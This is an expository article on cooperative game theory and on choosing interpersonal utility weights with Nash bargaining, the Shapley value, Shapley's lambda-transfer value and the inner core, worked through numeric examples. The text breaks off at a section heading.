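# Choosing utility weights with Shapley's lambda-transfer value and the inner core

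## Why weights have to be chosen, and the game theory needed to choose them

A common way to decide on behalf of several people is to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, which are numbers representing how much each person wants each outcome. The decision-maker multiplies each person's utilities by that person's weight, adds up the results for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total. A trustee with several beneficiaries, an arbitrator, a city council or an AI system serving several people can all work this way. The decision-maker can infer the utilities from people's choices, but not the weights, because nothing in one person's preferences fixes a rate of exchange between that person's utility and someone else's.

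Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together, has two ways of finding weights. Both start from what each group could secure without the rest, and both build on older ideas about utility, efficiency and bargaining. The lambda-transfer value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1967, requires weights under which an outcome is both efficient and a fair division (the Greek letter lambda stands for the weights). The inner core requires weights under which no group could do better on its own.

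### What a weight means

Suppose a council has one empty plot and can build a park, a library or a pool. Two residents, Ana and Ben, have these utilities:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Library | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Pool | 1 | 9 | 10 |

With equal weights the library wins. Whether that result means anything depends on where the numbers come from.

The standard account comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) restates it in a page. It applies to a person who can rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes, and whose ranking meets three conditions: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C; her preferences have no sudden jumps; and she doesn't mind swapping one prize in a lottery for another that she likes equally well. Such a person has a utility function in which the utility of a lottery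 is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's probability. Ana's 7 for the library therefore means that she is indifferent between the library for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the park and a one-third chance of the pool, because two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 1 is 7.

Utility of this kind is cardinal, meaning that it represents the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that bargaining theory needs more than a ranking, since bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". But the zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary. If u describes a person's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b.

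Now double all of Ana's numbers, to 20, 14 and 2. She would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles as before. The equal-weight totals, though, become 22, 20 and 11, and the council builds the park. Nobody's preferences have moved. Halve Ana's weight and the totals go back to 12, 13 and 10, and the library wins again. The decision depends only on the weight and the unit taken together, so "Ana and Ben count equally" has no content until someone says in which units. (Adding a constant to Ana's utilities does no harm here, because it raises every total by the same amount. The zero point starts to matter once a rule compares people's gains.)

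Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best settles the units only by convention, and adding an option can change the result. With the three options above, this method selects the library. Suppose somebody adds a car park, which Ana loathes (utility −20) and Ben finds middling (utility 5). This widens Ana's range so much that the difference between her utilities for the library and the pool shrinks to a fifth of that range. The totals are now 1.00 for the park, 1.47 for the library and 1.70 for the pool, so adding the car park makes the council build the pool instead of the library, even though it was never going to choose the car park.

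None of this is a defect in the theory of individual utility, which is meant to describe one person at a time. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) points out that nothing in that theory depends on comparisons between people. Any such comparison therefore has to come from outside the theory.

### Efficient outcomes and the weights behind them

If the council may also draw lots, it has more than three options. A lottery between the park and the library gives Ana and Ben a pair of utilities on the straight line between (10, 2) and (7, 6). The feasible set is the set of all utility pairs that the council can bring about. Lotteries make this set convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. An outcome is Pareto efficient, or just efficient, if no other feasible outcome gives someone more and nobody less. The efficient points form the frontier.

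Any outcome that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is efficient, since an alternative that helped someone and hurt nobody would have a larger sum. The converse matters more here: if the feasible set is convex, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum. Aumann's *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* proves this as a step in a longer proof. If we move the origin to the efficient point, the points at which everyone does better fill the inside of the positive quadrant, and the feasible set contains none of them. Because both sets are convex, a straight line through the origin can separate them (with more than two people, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). We can write that line as λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ = 0, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights. The feasible set lies on or below the line, so no feasible point has a larger weighted sum than the efficient one.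 The positive quadrant lies on the other side, so neither weight is negative, and at least one is positive. Together the weights give the direction perpendicular to the frontier at the efficient point, called the normal.

That argument depends on convexity. If the library's utilities were (5, 5) and lotteries were ruled out, the library would still be efficient among the three buildings, but no pair of weights would select it. It matches or beats the park only if Ana's weight is at most 0.6 times Ben's, and it matches or beats the pool only if her weight is at least as large as his. Allowing lotteries removes the problem, because a coin toss between the park and the pool gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 5.5 each, so the library is no longer efficient.

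So choosing an efficient outcome mostly amounts to choosing weights, and vice versa. A council that builds the library in the original table has implicitly treated one unit of Ana's utility as worth between 0.5 and 1.33 units of Ben's. This is a range because the library sits at a corner of the frontier, and many lines can touch a corner. On a flat stretch, one ratio fits many outcomes. At a ratio of exactly 4 to 3, the park, the library and every lottery between them tie, so the weights don't determine which to pick. Outcomes and ratios match one to one only where the frontier curves smoothly.

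Both exceptions appear in Nash's own examples. In one, Bill and Jack barter nine small goods without money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This outcome is a corner of the frontier. Checking the goods one at a time shows that the trade gives the highest weighted sum of gains for any weight on Bill between a third and a half of Jack's. When the two can also pay each other money, and each values it at a constant rate, the frontier becomes a straight line. The same ratio of weights then supports every division of the profit, so the weights don't determine how much each should get.

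### Games, coalitions and the core

A smooth frontier has infinitely many points, each with its own weights, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which weights to use. The lambda-transfer value and the inner core add information about what people could get without everyone's cooperation, and a cooperative game is the standard way to record it. A player is a person or group with its own utility function. A coalition is any non-empty group of players, from a single player to all of them. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, attaches to each coalition S a set V(S) of the payoff lists (one number for each member) that S can secure by itself. A game in this form is called a non-transferable utility (NTU) game. Working out V(S) for a real situation takes some judgement.

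A game with transferable utility (a TU game) is the special case in which each coalition has one total, v(S), that it can divide among its members however it likes. This case is convenient but makes strong assumptions. Kaneko and Wooders's *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* lists them: a divisible good such as money, players whose utility rises one for one with the amount of it they hold, and rules that let them pay each other. The paper also explains that players transfer money rather than utility, a point that is often misread. The total v(S) only describes which payoffs the coalition can reach, and any comparison between persons enters through the rule for dividing that total.

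Their example of a vote shows how much side payments change the possible outcomes. Three players choose between two policies by majority. The first policy is worth 10 to player 1, 10 to player 2 and nothing to player 3. The second is worth 15 to player 3 and nothing to the others. If the players can pay each other, all three together can secure a total of 20, as can players 1 and 2 without player 3. Player 3 and either of the others can secure 15, and a player alone can secure 0. Players 1 and 2 could then each pay 5 to player 3, giving the division (5, 5, 10). Without payments, the only outcomes are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), plus lotteries between them if the rules allow any.

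A coalition blocks a proposed outcome if it can secure, by itself, more for each of its members. The core is the set of feasible payoff lists that no coalition blocks, so these are the outcomes that would last. The core is empty in the voting game with side payments. To keep every pair from blocking, players 1 and 2 need at least 20 between them and each of the other two pairs needs at least 15, which makes 50 in all. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the three payoffs would have to add up to at least 25, but there are only 20 to share. Without side payments, the core has exactly one point, (10, 10, 0). Players 1 and 2 block anything else by voting for the first policy, and player 3 cannot offer either of them anything better.

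This difference matters when we weight utilities, because adding up weighted utilities treats an NTU game as a TU game at some rate of exchange. A coalition can look much stronger in the TU game than it is in the NTU game.

### The Shapley value

The core is the set of stable outcomes, and it can be empty or very large. In 1953, Shapley proposed a rule that instead selects one fair division of the total in every TU game. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley 1967) explains this rule in a way that makes the division easy to compute. The players enter a room one at a time, with all orders equally likely. Each player receives the amount his arrival adds to the total that the people in the room can secure. A player's Shapley value is the average of what he receives over all the orders.

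As a formula, for player i in a game with n players,

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that i arrives to complete exactly the coalition S. The second is what i adds on arrival.

One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves. Player 1 owns a left glove, and players 2 and 3 own a right glove each. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless, so v is 1 for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and all three together, and 0 for every other coalition. Player 1 adds $1 unless he comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, so his value is 4/6, or about 0.667. Player 2 adds $1 only in the order 1, 2, 3, so his value is 1/6, or about 0.167. Player 3's value is also 1/6, and the three values sum to $1.

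Shapley proved that this way of averaging is the only rule that meets four conditions: the payoffs add up to v of the group of all players; players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same; a player who never adds anything gets nothing; and when two games are added together, each player's payoffs are added as well. *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, Hart's lecture notes, sketches the proof, which the glove game can illustrate. Consider a game in which a coalition earns $1 if it includes every member of some fixed team, and nothing otherwise. By the first three conditions, the team splits the dollar equally and outsiders get nothing. The glove game is the game with team {1, 2}, plus the game with team {1, 3}, minus the game with team {1, 2, 3}. Adding and subtracting the payoffs gives player 1 a half plus a half minus a third, which is two-thirds, and gives each of the other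 two a half minus a third, which is one-sixth. Any TU game can be broken up into team games like these, so the fourth condition determines the payoffs in every game.

The fourth condition, additivity, has the least moral appeal. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. In 1985, H. P. Young derived the same rule without additivity, from efficiency, equal treatment, and the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on what he adds to coalitions.

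The glove market's core is the single point (1, 0, 0), which is quite different from its value. If player 3 got anything, players 1 and 2 would have less than a dollar between them and could do better by leaving together. The same argument applies to player 2. Shapley thought it a merit of the value that it gives the crowded side of the market some credit for its bargaining power. But players 1 and 2 would block the value, because it gives them only 0.833 between them and they could secure 1 on their own. Fairness and resistance to blocking are therefore different criteria, and weights that suit one may not suit the other.

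### Nash's solution, and weights that come out of it

With two players, the only coalitions are the single players and the whole group, and the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Nash described it with a convex feasible set and a disagreement point, the pair of utilities the players get if they fail to agree. Since the zero of each utility scale is arbitrary, he put the disagreement point at (0, 0). He then assumed that the players don't settle for an outcome if another gives both of them more, that they gain equally if the feasible set is symmetric, and that removing options they would not have picked doesn't change the solution. Because the units of utility are also arbitrary, the solution can't depend on them.

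These assumptions single out the point at which the product of the two players' gains is largest. We can choose units in which that point is (1, 1). No feasible point can have gains that add up to more than 2, because if one did, some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. The first two assumptions pick (1, 1) in the square, and the third keeps the solution there when the square is reduced to the original set.

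On the frontier x₂ = 1 − x₁², with disagreement at (0, 0), the product of gains is x₁(1 − x₁²), which is largest where 1 − 3x₁² = 0. That gives x₁ = 1/√3, about 0.577, and x₂ = 2/3, about 0.667. The normal to the frontier at any point is (2x₁, 1), so the weights at the solution are in the ratio 1.155 to 1. Player 1's weighted gain is 1.155 × 0.577 ≈ 0.667, and player 2's is 1 × 0.667 = 0.667. With these weights, the outcome has the largest weighted sum on the frontier and gives the players equal weighted gains.

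One can run the search in the other direction, from weights to outcomes. Fix player 2's weight at 1, try different weights for player 1, and for each one find the outcome with the largest weighted sum:

| Weight on player 1 | Best outcome | Weighted gain, player 1 | Weighted gain, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | (0.500, 0.750) | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1.155 | (0.577, 0.667) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1.300 | (0.650, 0.578) | 0.845 | 0.578 |

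Every row is efficient, but the weighted gains are equal only in the middle row. Hart calls the two requirements utilitarian (maximize the weighted sum) and egalitarian (share the weighted gains equally). Nash's solution is the point where a single set of weights satisfies both. Without weights, the utilitarian solution is (0.5, 0.75) and the egalitarian solution is about (0.618, 0.618). Nash's solution lies between them, as Rachmilevitch notes it does in every two-player problem.

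The difficulty with Ana's scale no longer arises. Doubling player 1's utilities moves the solution to (1.155, 0.667), which is the same outcome in new units. The ratio of weights falls to 0.577 to 1 and the weighted gains are still 0.667 each, so nobody has to decide beforehand what a unit of player 1's utility is worth.

The weights depend on the disagreement point. Suppose player 1 could get 0.5 without any agreement, while player 2 still gets 0. The product of gains is now largest at about (0.768, 0.411), and the ratio of weights rises to 1.535 to 1. Player 1's preferences and the options open to the pair haven't changed, but his utility counts for more because he has a better fallback. Someone who wants weights to express how much each person matters may well object to this, though it is much easier to accept as an account of bargaining.

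Shapley took the two-player case as a model for games in general. In his 1967 paper on utility comparison, an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the players' utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. The later printing, *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), describes comparison between persons as a "nonbasic, derivative concept", meaning that it is a result of the solution rather than an input. Shapley's condition tests for consistency but doesn't provide a mechanism by which people arrive at the weights. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, treats the lack of such a mechanism as an open question even for two players.

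Nash's product is not enough with three players, because it depends only on what the whole group can earn and what each player has alone, not on what pairs can earn. In the glove market it gives each trader a third of a dollar, so player 1 gets nothing extra for his scarce glove. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the usual minimum requirements for a rule in the general case: it should agree with the Shapley value in TU games and with Nash's solution for two players, and rescaling one player's utility should rescale that player's payoff in the same way and leave the other payoffs unchanged. Shapley suggested introducing hypothetical exchange rates between the players' utilities and looking for rates at which the players can reach the Shapley value without actually transferring any utility. Applying this to a particular game first requires knowing what every coalition can secure,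 including the pairs.

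## Writing down what each coalition can secure

The lambda-transfer value and the inner core both take the sets V(S) as given, so a mistake in these sets affects the weights. These sets are easy to write down for a market, because a group of traders can divide the goods its members brought, and outsiders can't change how much those goods are worth to the members.

Elsewhere, what a group can get usually depends on what everyone else does. The analyst then has to decide how the outsiders would behave if the group acted on its own, and that decision can change the result substantially even though nobody's preferences change.

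### Guarantees against outsiders

The cautious alpha definition counts only what a coalition S can guarantee. A payoff list belongs to V(S) if the members of S have a joint plan that gives each of them at least their listed payoff, whatever the outsiders do. The more generous beta definition counts whatever the outsiders can't prevent. A list belongs to V(S) if, for every plan the outsiders might adopt, S has a reply that gives each member at least their listed payoff. A plan can be a lottery over actions. Under the beta definition, S knows the odds in the outsiders' lottery when it replies, but not the result.

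The alpha and beta definitions can give different payoffs. Suppose two neighbours share one night guard, who can watch only one house, and a burglar will visit one of the two. Each neighbour's utility is 1 if her house is safe and 0 if the burglar robs it. If the neighbours toss a coin to place the guard, each is safe with probability at least one half, and no plan guarantees more than that to both. The best equal payoff under the alpha definition is therefore (0.5, 0.5). Under the beta definition, the neighbours know how likely the burglar is to pick each house before they place the guard. His most damaging plan is then to pick a house by tossing a coin. If they also toss a coin, he robs each house with probability one quarter, so the best equal payoff is (0.75, 0.75).

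The gap arises because a guarantee has to hold for each neighbour separately. With the guard placed at random, the expected number of safe houses is 1.5 wherever the burglar goes, but he can put all the risk on one neighbour. If the neighbours could compensate each other in money, they could guarantee 0.75 each. Kaneko and Wooders explain that the definitions always agree in games with side payments because of von Neumann's minimax theorem. It shows that in a contest over a single number, a side that can use lotteries loses nothing by committing to its plan first. They also note that the core built on the beta definition is closely related to the folk theorem, which describes what people can sustain when they play the same game repeatedly. This connection makes sense because people who keep meeting the same opponents can learn their habits.

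### What a threat is worth

Both definitions assume that outsiders will harm the coalition as much as they can, even if they also hurt themselves, which can give odd results. Cora owns land upstream from Dev's farm. If they build an irrigation channel together, they earn 100 (in thousands of dollars a year) and can divide it as they like. On their own, Cora earns 20 and Dev 40. Cora could also divert the stream, which would cost her 5 and Dev 30, leaving Cora with 15 and Dev with 10.

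Cora can guarantee herself 20 by leaving the stream alone. Dev can guarantee himself only 10, because Cora might divert it. The Shapley value for two players gives each of them the amount they can secure alone plus half of the surplus from cooperating, so Cora gets 55 and Dev gets 45. But Cora would have to leave the stream alone to get her 20 and divert it to hold Dev to 10, and she can't do both.

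*A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi 1963) removed this inconsistency by making the threats part of the game, as Nash had done for two players in 1953. Each side declares what it will do if talks fail. The two threats together fix the disagreement point, and the players then agree on the best joint outcome and share the gain. When they can pay each other, each ends up with half of the total plus half of the difference between their own fallback and the other's. The total is 100 whatever they threaten, so Cora chooses her threat to make her fallback minus Dev's as large as possible, and Dev chooses his to make it as small as possible. Diverting the stream raises this difference from −20 to 5, so Cora threatens to do it.

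A third approach is to assume peaceful separation, in which people who fail to agree simply get on with their own business. This gives three different divisions of the same 100:

| Definition | Cora's fallback | Dev's fallback | Cora gets | Dev gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Variable threats | 15 | 10 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Peaceful separation | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Under the threat definition, being able to divert the stream is worth 12.5 to Cora, although she never does it and would lose money if she did. Under peaceful separation, it is worth nothing. In general, such a threat gains her half of the amount by which Dev's loss exceeds her own. If diverting the stream cost her 40, the threat would gain her nothing and the variable-threat division would go back to 40 and 60, but the guarantee definition would still give her 55.

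When players can't pay each other, threats change the weights as well as the payoffs. Suppose the frontier is x₂ = 1 − x₁², as in the earlier bargaining example, and that without an agreement player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 0.5. Nash's solution is then (0.408, 0.833), and the ratio of player 1's weight to player 2's is 0.816. If player 1 finds a way to push player 2's fallback down to 0 without lowering his own, the solution moves to (0.577, 0.667) and the ratio rises by 41%, to 1.155.

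With more than two players, every coalition S faces the coalition of everyone else. If the players can pay each other, and D(S) is the largest lead in total payoff that S can be sure of over the outsiders when each side tries to maximize its own lead, then

v(S) = ½ [v(N) + D(S)],

where N is the group of all players. The players then receive the Shapley value of this game. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) derives a threat-based value of this kind from axioms such as symmetry and additivity, and suggests that "Nash–Harsanyi–Shapley solution" would have been a fitting name for it. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* starts instead from a game in which every set of players picks a joint threat and a settlement function turns the threats into an outcome. With transferable utility, two axioms leave only one possible settlement function, and it is closely related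 to the Shapley value.

The lead D(S) adds up different people's utilities, so without side payments, calculating it requires weights. The best threat may change with those weights, so the analyst has to find the sets V(S) and the weights together.

Some evidence suggests that threats matter when people bargain. Sakurai (1990), in *Modeling Strategic Threats*, compared the guarantee definition with Harsanyi's in an experiment and found that Harsanyi's described the results significantly more accurately. That is a good reason to use Harsanyi's definition to predict a negotiation. But a trustee or an arbitrator has to choose a division rather than predict one, and it's hard to see why they should give someone a larger share for being able to flood or dry out a neighbour's land.

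### Trying to take the threats out

*Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, aims to show that the Nash solution, the Shapley value and the cooperation–competition (CoCo) value are forms of the same idea. The CoCo value, which applies to two players who can pay each other, accounts for threats differently, by splitting the game into two parts. In one part, both players receive the average of their payoffs. In the other, each receives half of the difference between their own payoff and the other's. Cora and Dev cooperate fully in the first part, which is worth 50 to each. They compete in the second, where diverting the stream adds 2.5 to Cora's payoff and subtracts 2.5 from Dev's. Cora's total is 52.5 and Dev's is 47.5, the same as with variable threats.

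Diffractor's follow-up, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, points out that if you acquire an option that you don't care about and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, this rule lets you demand $500 for not using it. People who expect to bargain under the rule therefore have a reason to invent nastier options. The post also shows that fixing this requires giving up one of the CoCo value's axioms, because together they allow no other solution. The axiom to give up is that gaining more actions never lowers a player's payoff. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other, is a counterexample. If a driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of his own, any sensible opponent swerves. If he gains a steering wheel, the opponent will start demanding that he swerve some of the time.

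Diffractor's replacement is a fallback that both sides would want to carry out. The players settle on a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal tells each of them what to do and nobody gains by disobeying. They then split the surplus over that fallback equally. Algorithms can find correlated equilibria quickly, which isn't true of Nash equilibria in general. Cora's threat has no effect under this rule, because diverting the stream would leave her 5 worse off. The fallback is (20, 40), and she ends up with 40. But the rule doesn't protect Dev from harm that benefits Cora. If diverting the stream made her 5 better off, the fallback would be (25, 10) and she would end up with 57.5.

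The post leaves two problems open. The first is that a game usually has many correlated equilibria, and the rule doesn't specify which one is the fallback. Even in the $1,000 example, the option costs nothing to use, so using it and not using it are both equilibria, and the payment could be anything from nothing to $500. The second is how to define v(S) with more than two players. The Shapley value needs a single number for every coalition, but the outsiders might act as one player or without coordinating, and each assumption can have several equilibria. Diffractor calls the proposal fairly dissatisfying but thinks it addresses the right issue.

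### Pure bargaining, and options in between

None of this affects intermediate coalitions in a pure bargaining game, where only an agreement among all the players produces a gain and any smaller group gets just what its members would get separately. After everyone's utilities are multiplied by their weights, the Shapley value gives each player their weighted fallback plus an equal share of the weighted surplus. This condition picked out Nash's solution for two players, so in these games the lambda-transfer value is Nash's solution extended to any number of players. If the feasible set is convex, the inner core contains every efficient outcome that leaves nobody below their fallback, because no intermediate coalition can object. Coalition-proofness therefore hardly narrows the choice of weights.

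This changes when intermediate coalitions have real options. If three partners can earn 120 together and nothing otherwise, each gets 40 by symmetry. If partners 1 and 2 could also earn 60 without partner 3, the Shapley value becomes 50, 50 and 20. Partner 3 loses half of his share, even though partners 1 and 2 had no reason to leave, since they already got 80 between them.

Ray and Vohra (2024) take this as a reason to treat the options of coalitions differently from disagreement points. In their solution, the players still maximize the product of their gains over the disagreement point, but a coalition's threat only constrains the outcome. On their own, partners 1 and 2 would split their 60 equally. Since 30 each is less than the 40 they are already getting, their threat has no effect and the division stays at 40 each. Ray and Vohra also limit what a coalition can threaten by what its own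 subgroups could threaten in turn. For convex payoff sets, the result is the same as if each coalition's only threat were its ordinary Nash solution. In the lambda-transfer value, every entry in V(S) can serve as a bargaining chip, even one that nobody would use, whereas the inner core uses the entries only as constraints.

### The shape of the sets

Later results also require the sets V(S) to have certain shapes. These are the usual conditions:

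| Condition | Meaning | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The set includes its own boundary | A largest weighted sum exists, so the lambda-transfer game is well defined |
| Bounded above | No weighted sum can grow without limit | The same |
| Comprehensive | If a coalition can secure a payoff list, it can also secure any list that gives members less | Harsanyi's value, which uses equal weighted gains |
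| Convex | Any mixture of two attainable lists is attainable | Finding weights for every efficient outcome, and proving that a lambda-transfer value exists |
| Smooth | The frontier has no corners | Only one ratio of weights fits each outcome; the standard axioms for the lambda-transfer and Harsanyi values |
| Non-level | Along the frontier, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses | All weights are positive |

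Games with side payments meet the second condition only for equal weights. If two players can divide $10 freely and player 1's weight is twice player 2's, moving another dollar from player 2 to player 1 always raises the weighted sum, so the sum has no maximum.

Lotteries make V(S) convex only if the members of a coalition randomize jointly. Two friends who want to meet but disagree on whether to go to the beach or the cinema can toss one coin and both follow the result. If each tosses a separate coin, they miss each other half the time. Kaneko and Wooders therefore let a coalition choose a single probability distribution over all combinations of its members' actions, which makes V(S) convex under both the alpha and beta definitions.

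The lambda-transfer value and the inner core require the set of payoff lists to be convex only for the group of all players. For smaller coalitions, they use only the largest weighted sum, which mixing two payoff lists can't increase. The ordinary core and Harsanyi's value depend on the whole set of payoff lists each coalition can secure, so allowing a coalition to draw lots can change the core or the value.

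Smoothness and non-levelness often fail in practice. When a coalition chooses from a finite list of options and lotteries over them, its frontier always has corners, unless it is a single point or a straight edge. Letting players throw utility away creates level edges. The standard remedy is to round the set off slightly, solve the rounded problem and examine how the solution changes as the rounding shrinks.

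### Mistakes to look for

With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions: 7 for three players, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Few people will write down 1,023 sets, but leaving out a coalition, even one that seems unimportant, means assuming that its members can do nothing together. In the partnership above, leaving out the pair would leave each of its members with 10 less. A coalition with no joint project still needs an entry, made up of what its members can do separately.

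It's also easy to count an option twice, particularly when two groups rely on the same asset, such as a truck. A useful check is to take two coalitions with no members in common and compare the sum of their totals with the total for the two combined. The combined group could normally do what the two groups would have done separately, so its total should be at least as large. If it is smaller, both groups may have been planning to use the same asset. Money can cause the same error. In one of Kaneko and Wooders's examples, three people vote on how to divide a dollar. The options already include every possible division, so allowing side payments adds nothing, and a model that gave the voters a second dollar to pay each other with would describe a different game. Kaneko and Wooders also warn that in large games, the required payments can exceed what a player has.

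Threats are harder to check. One test is to ask what a coalition would do once talks had failed for good and threats could no longer influence anyone. Cora wouldn't divert the stream at a cost of 5, so by this test the diversion doesn't belong in the calculation. A commenter on Diffractor's post objects that people can choose a policy in advance, and that carrying out threats may be a good policy for someone who expects others to give in. Cora might then divert the stream after all. The commenter suggests setting the disagreement point at whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but that is hard to observe if the people involved have always reached an agreement.

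## Computing Shapley's lambda-transfer value

After choosing the sets V(S), the analyst can search for weights. Shapley presented his method at a colloquium in Aix-en-Provence in 1967 and published it in 1969.

The method treats weighted utility as if the players could transfer it, and looks for weights under which they can reach the Shapley value without any transfers. It accepts any set of weights that passes this test rather than fixing one in advance, as Kohlberg and Neyman explain in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games* (2015).

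Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, gives the exact definition. For positive weights λ, the lambda-transfer game has

v(S) = the largest Σ λᵢxᵢ over all payoff lists x in V(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S. A lambda-transfer value is a payoff list y in V(N) such that

λᵢyᵢ = φᵢ(v) for every player i,

where φᵢ(v) is player i's Shapley value in the lambda-transfer game. The definition doesn't need a separate condition for efficiency. Shapley values always add up to v(N), so the weighted sum of y is the largest that the whole group can achieve.

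In the simplest case, which Salamanca Lugo uses for another purpose in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, two players can make only one agreement, and both get 0 without it. Suppose the agreement is worth 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. With equal weights, the total is 5 and the Shapley value gives each player 2.5, which isn't possible. With weights of 1 and 4, the weighted total is 8 and the Shapley value gives each player 4. Dividing by the weights gives 4 and 1, the payoffs from the agreement.

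Aumann notes that Shapley treated the weights as part of the solution, at least as important as the payoffs. But this example shows that the weights need not influence the outcome. The players could make only one agreement. Player 2 has four times player 1's weight because he gains a quarter as much from it, so their weighted gains are equal.

### The procedure

To find a value:

1. Choose a positive weight for each player. Only the ratios matter, so one weight can stay fixed at 1.
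2. For every coalition S, find the largest weighted sum in V(S) and call it v(S).
3. Compute the Shapley value of v.
4. Divide each player's Shapley value by that player's weight.
5. Check whether the resulting payoff list is in V(N). If it is, it is a lambda-transfer value. If not, change the weights and return to step 2.

Step 2 takes most of the computation because it requires a separate maximization for each coalition every time the weights change. If a coalition chooses from a finite list of options and lotteries over them, the analyst only has to compare the options themselves.

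Myerson points out in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory* that imaginary transfers can extend any solution for TU games to games without transferable utility. For example, using the core instead of the Shapley value in step 3 gives the inner core.

### A game with three players

Suppose that each player alone can secure 0, and that the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} can secure 0 for each member. Players 1 and 2 together can secure any non-negative payoffs in the disk x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. All three together can secure any non-negative payoffs in the ball x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ≤ 2.

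On a disk or a ball, the weighted sum is largest where the payoffs are proportional to the weights, and the maximum is the radius times the length of the list of weights. So

v({1, 2}) = √(λ₁² + λ₂²) and v(N) = √2 · √(λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²),

and every other coalition has a total of 0.

Player 3 adds something only when he arrives last, which happens in two of the six orders. His Shapley value is therefore a third of v(N) − v({1, 2}). Players 1 and 2 contribute equally to every coalition, so they share the rest equally.

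With all weights equal to 1, v({1, 2}) is 1.414 and v(N) is 2.449. The Shapley value is (1.052, 1.052, 0.345), and dividing by the weights leaves it unchanged. The squares of these payoffs add up to 2.33, which is more than 2, so the payoff vector lies outside the ball and these weights don't give a lambda-transfer value.

We can tell how to change the weights by comparing this list with the outcome that maximizes the weighted sum, which gives each player 0.816. Player 3 would get much more from it than his Shapley value of 0.345, so his weight is too high. The table shows what happens when we lower it and keep the other two weights at 1.

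| Weight on player 3 | Payoffs required by the Shapley value | Payoffs that maximize the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.052, 1.052, 0.345) | (0.816, 0.816, 0.816) |
| 0.75 | (0.990, 0.990, 0.378) | (0.883, 0.883, 0.663) |
| 0.5 | (0.943, 0.943, 0.471) | (0.943, 0.943, 0.471) |
| 0.25 | (0.913, 0.913, 0.822) | (0.985, 0.985, 0.246) |

With weights (1, 1, 0.5), v({1, 2}) is still 1.414 and v(N) is 2.121. The Shapley value is (0.943, 0.943, 0.236), and dividing player 3's share by 0.5 gives a payoff of 0.471. The squares of the payoffs now add up to exactly 2, so the list is feasible.

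A decision-maker who maximizes x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ over the ball reaches the same outcome. The best payoffs are proportional to the vector (1, 1, 0.5), which has length 1.5. Scaling it to the ball's radius of 1.414 multiplies each entry by 1.414/1.5, or 0.943, and gives (0.943, 0.943, 0.471).

The list from step 4 can be feasible only if it matches the best outcome. Its weighted sum is always v(N), the largest that any feasible outcome can have, so the list lies on a plane that touches the ball only at the best outcome.

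We can also find the weight of 0.5 directly. Let the weights be (1, 1, t), and let r = √(2 + t²). Player 3's payoff is √2(r − 1)/(3t) according to the Shapley value and √2t/r at the best outcome. Setting these equal gives r(r − 1) = 3t². Since t² = r² − 2, this simplifies to 2r² + r − 6 = 0. The only positive solution is r = 1.5, so t = 0.5.

The game has no other value. Players 1 and 2 always have equal Shapley values, and their weighted payoffs at the best outcome are proportional to the squares of their weights. Their weights must therefore be equal, which gives the equation we just solved.

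If players 1 and 2 had no option of their own, this would be a pure bargaining game, and equal weights would give each player 0.816. With that option, player 3's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and his payoff from 0.816 to 0.471, even though players 1 and 2 would get only 0.707 each by using it.

Comparing the two lists can mislead when the frontier has a flat edge. In one of Aumann's examples, two players can each secure 0 alone, and together they can secure any payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8. With weights of 1 and 2, the largest weighted sum is 8, so the Shapley value gives each player a weighted payoff of 4, and the actual payoffs are (4, 2). This is the game's value. But (0, 4) also has a weighted sum of 8, and a program that maximizes the sum might well return it instead. Comparing it with (4, 2) would then wrongly suggest that the weights had failed. The reliable test, given in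 step 5, is whether the payoffs computed from the Shapley value are feasible.

### Why a value usually exists

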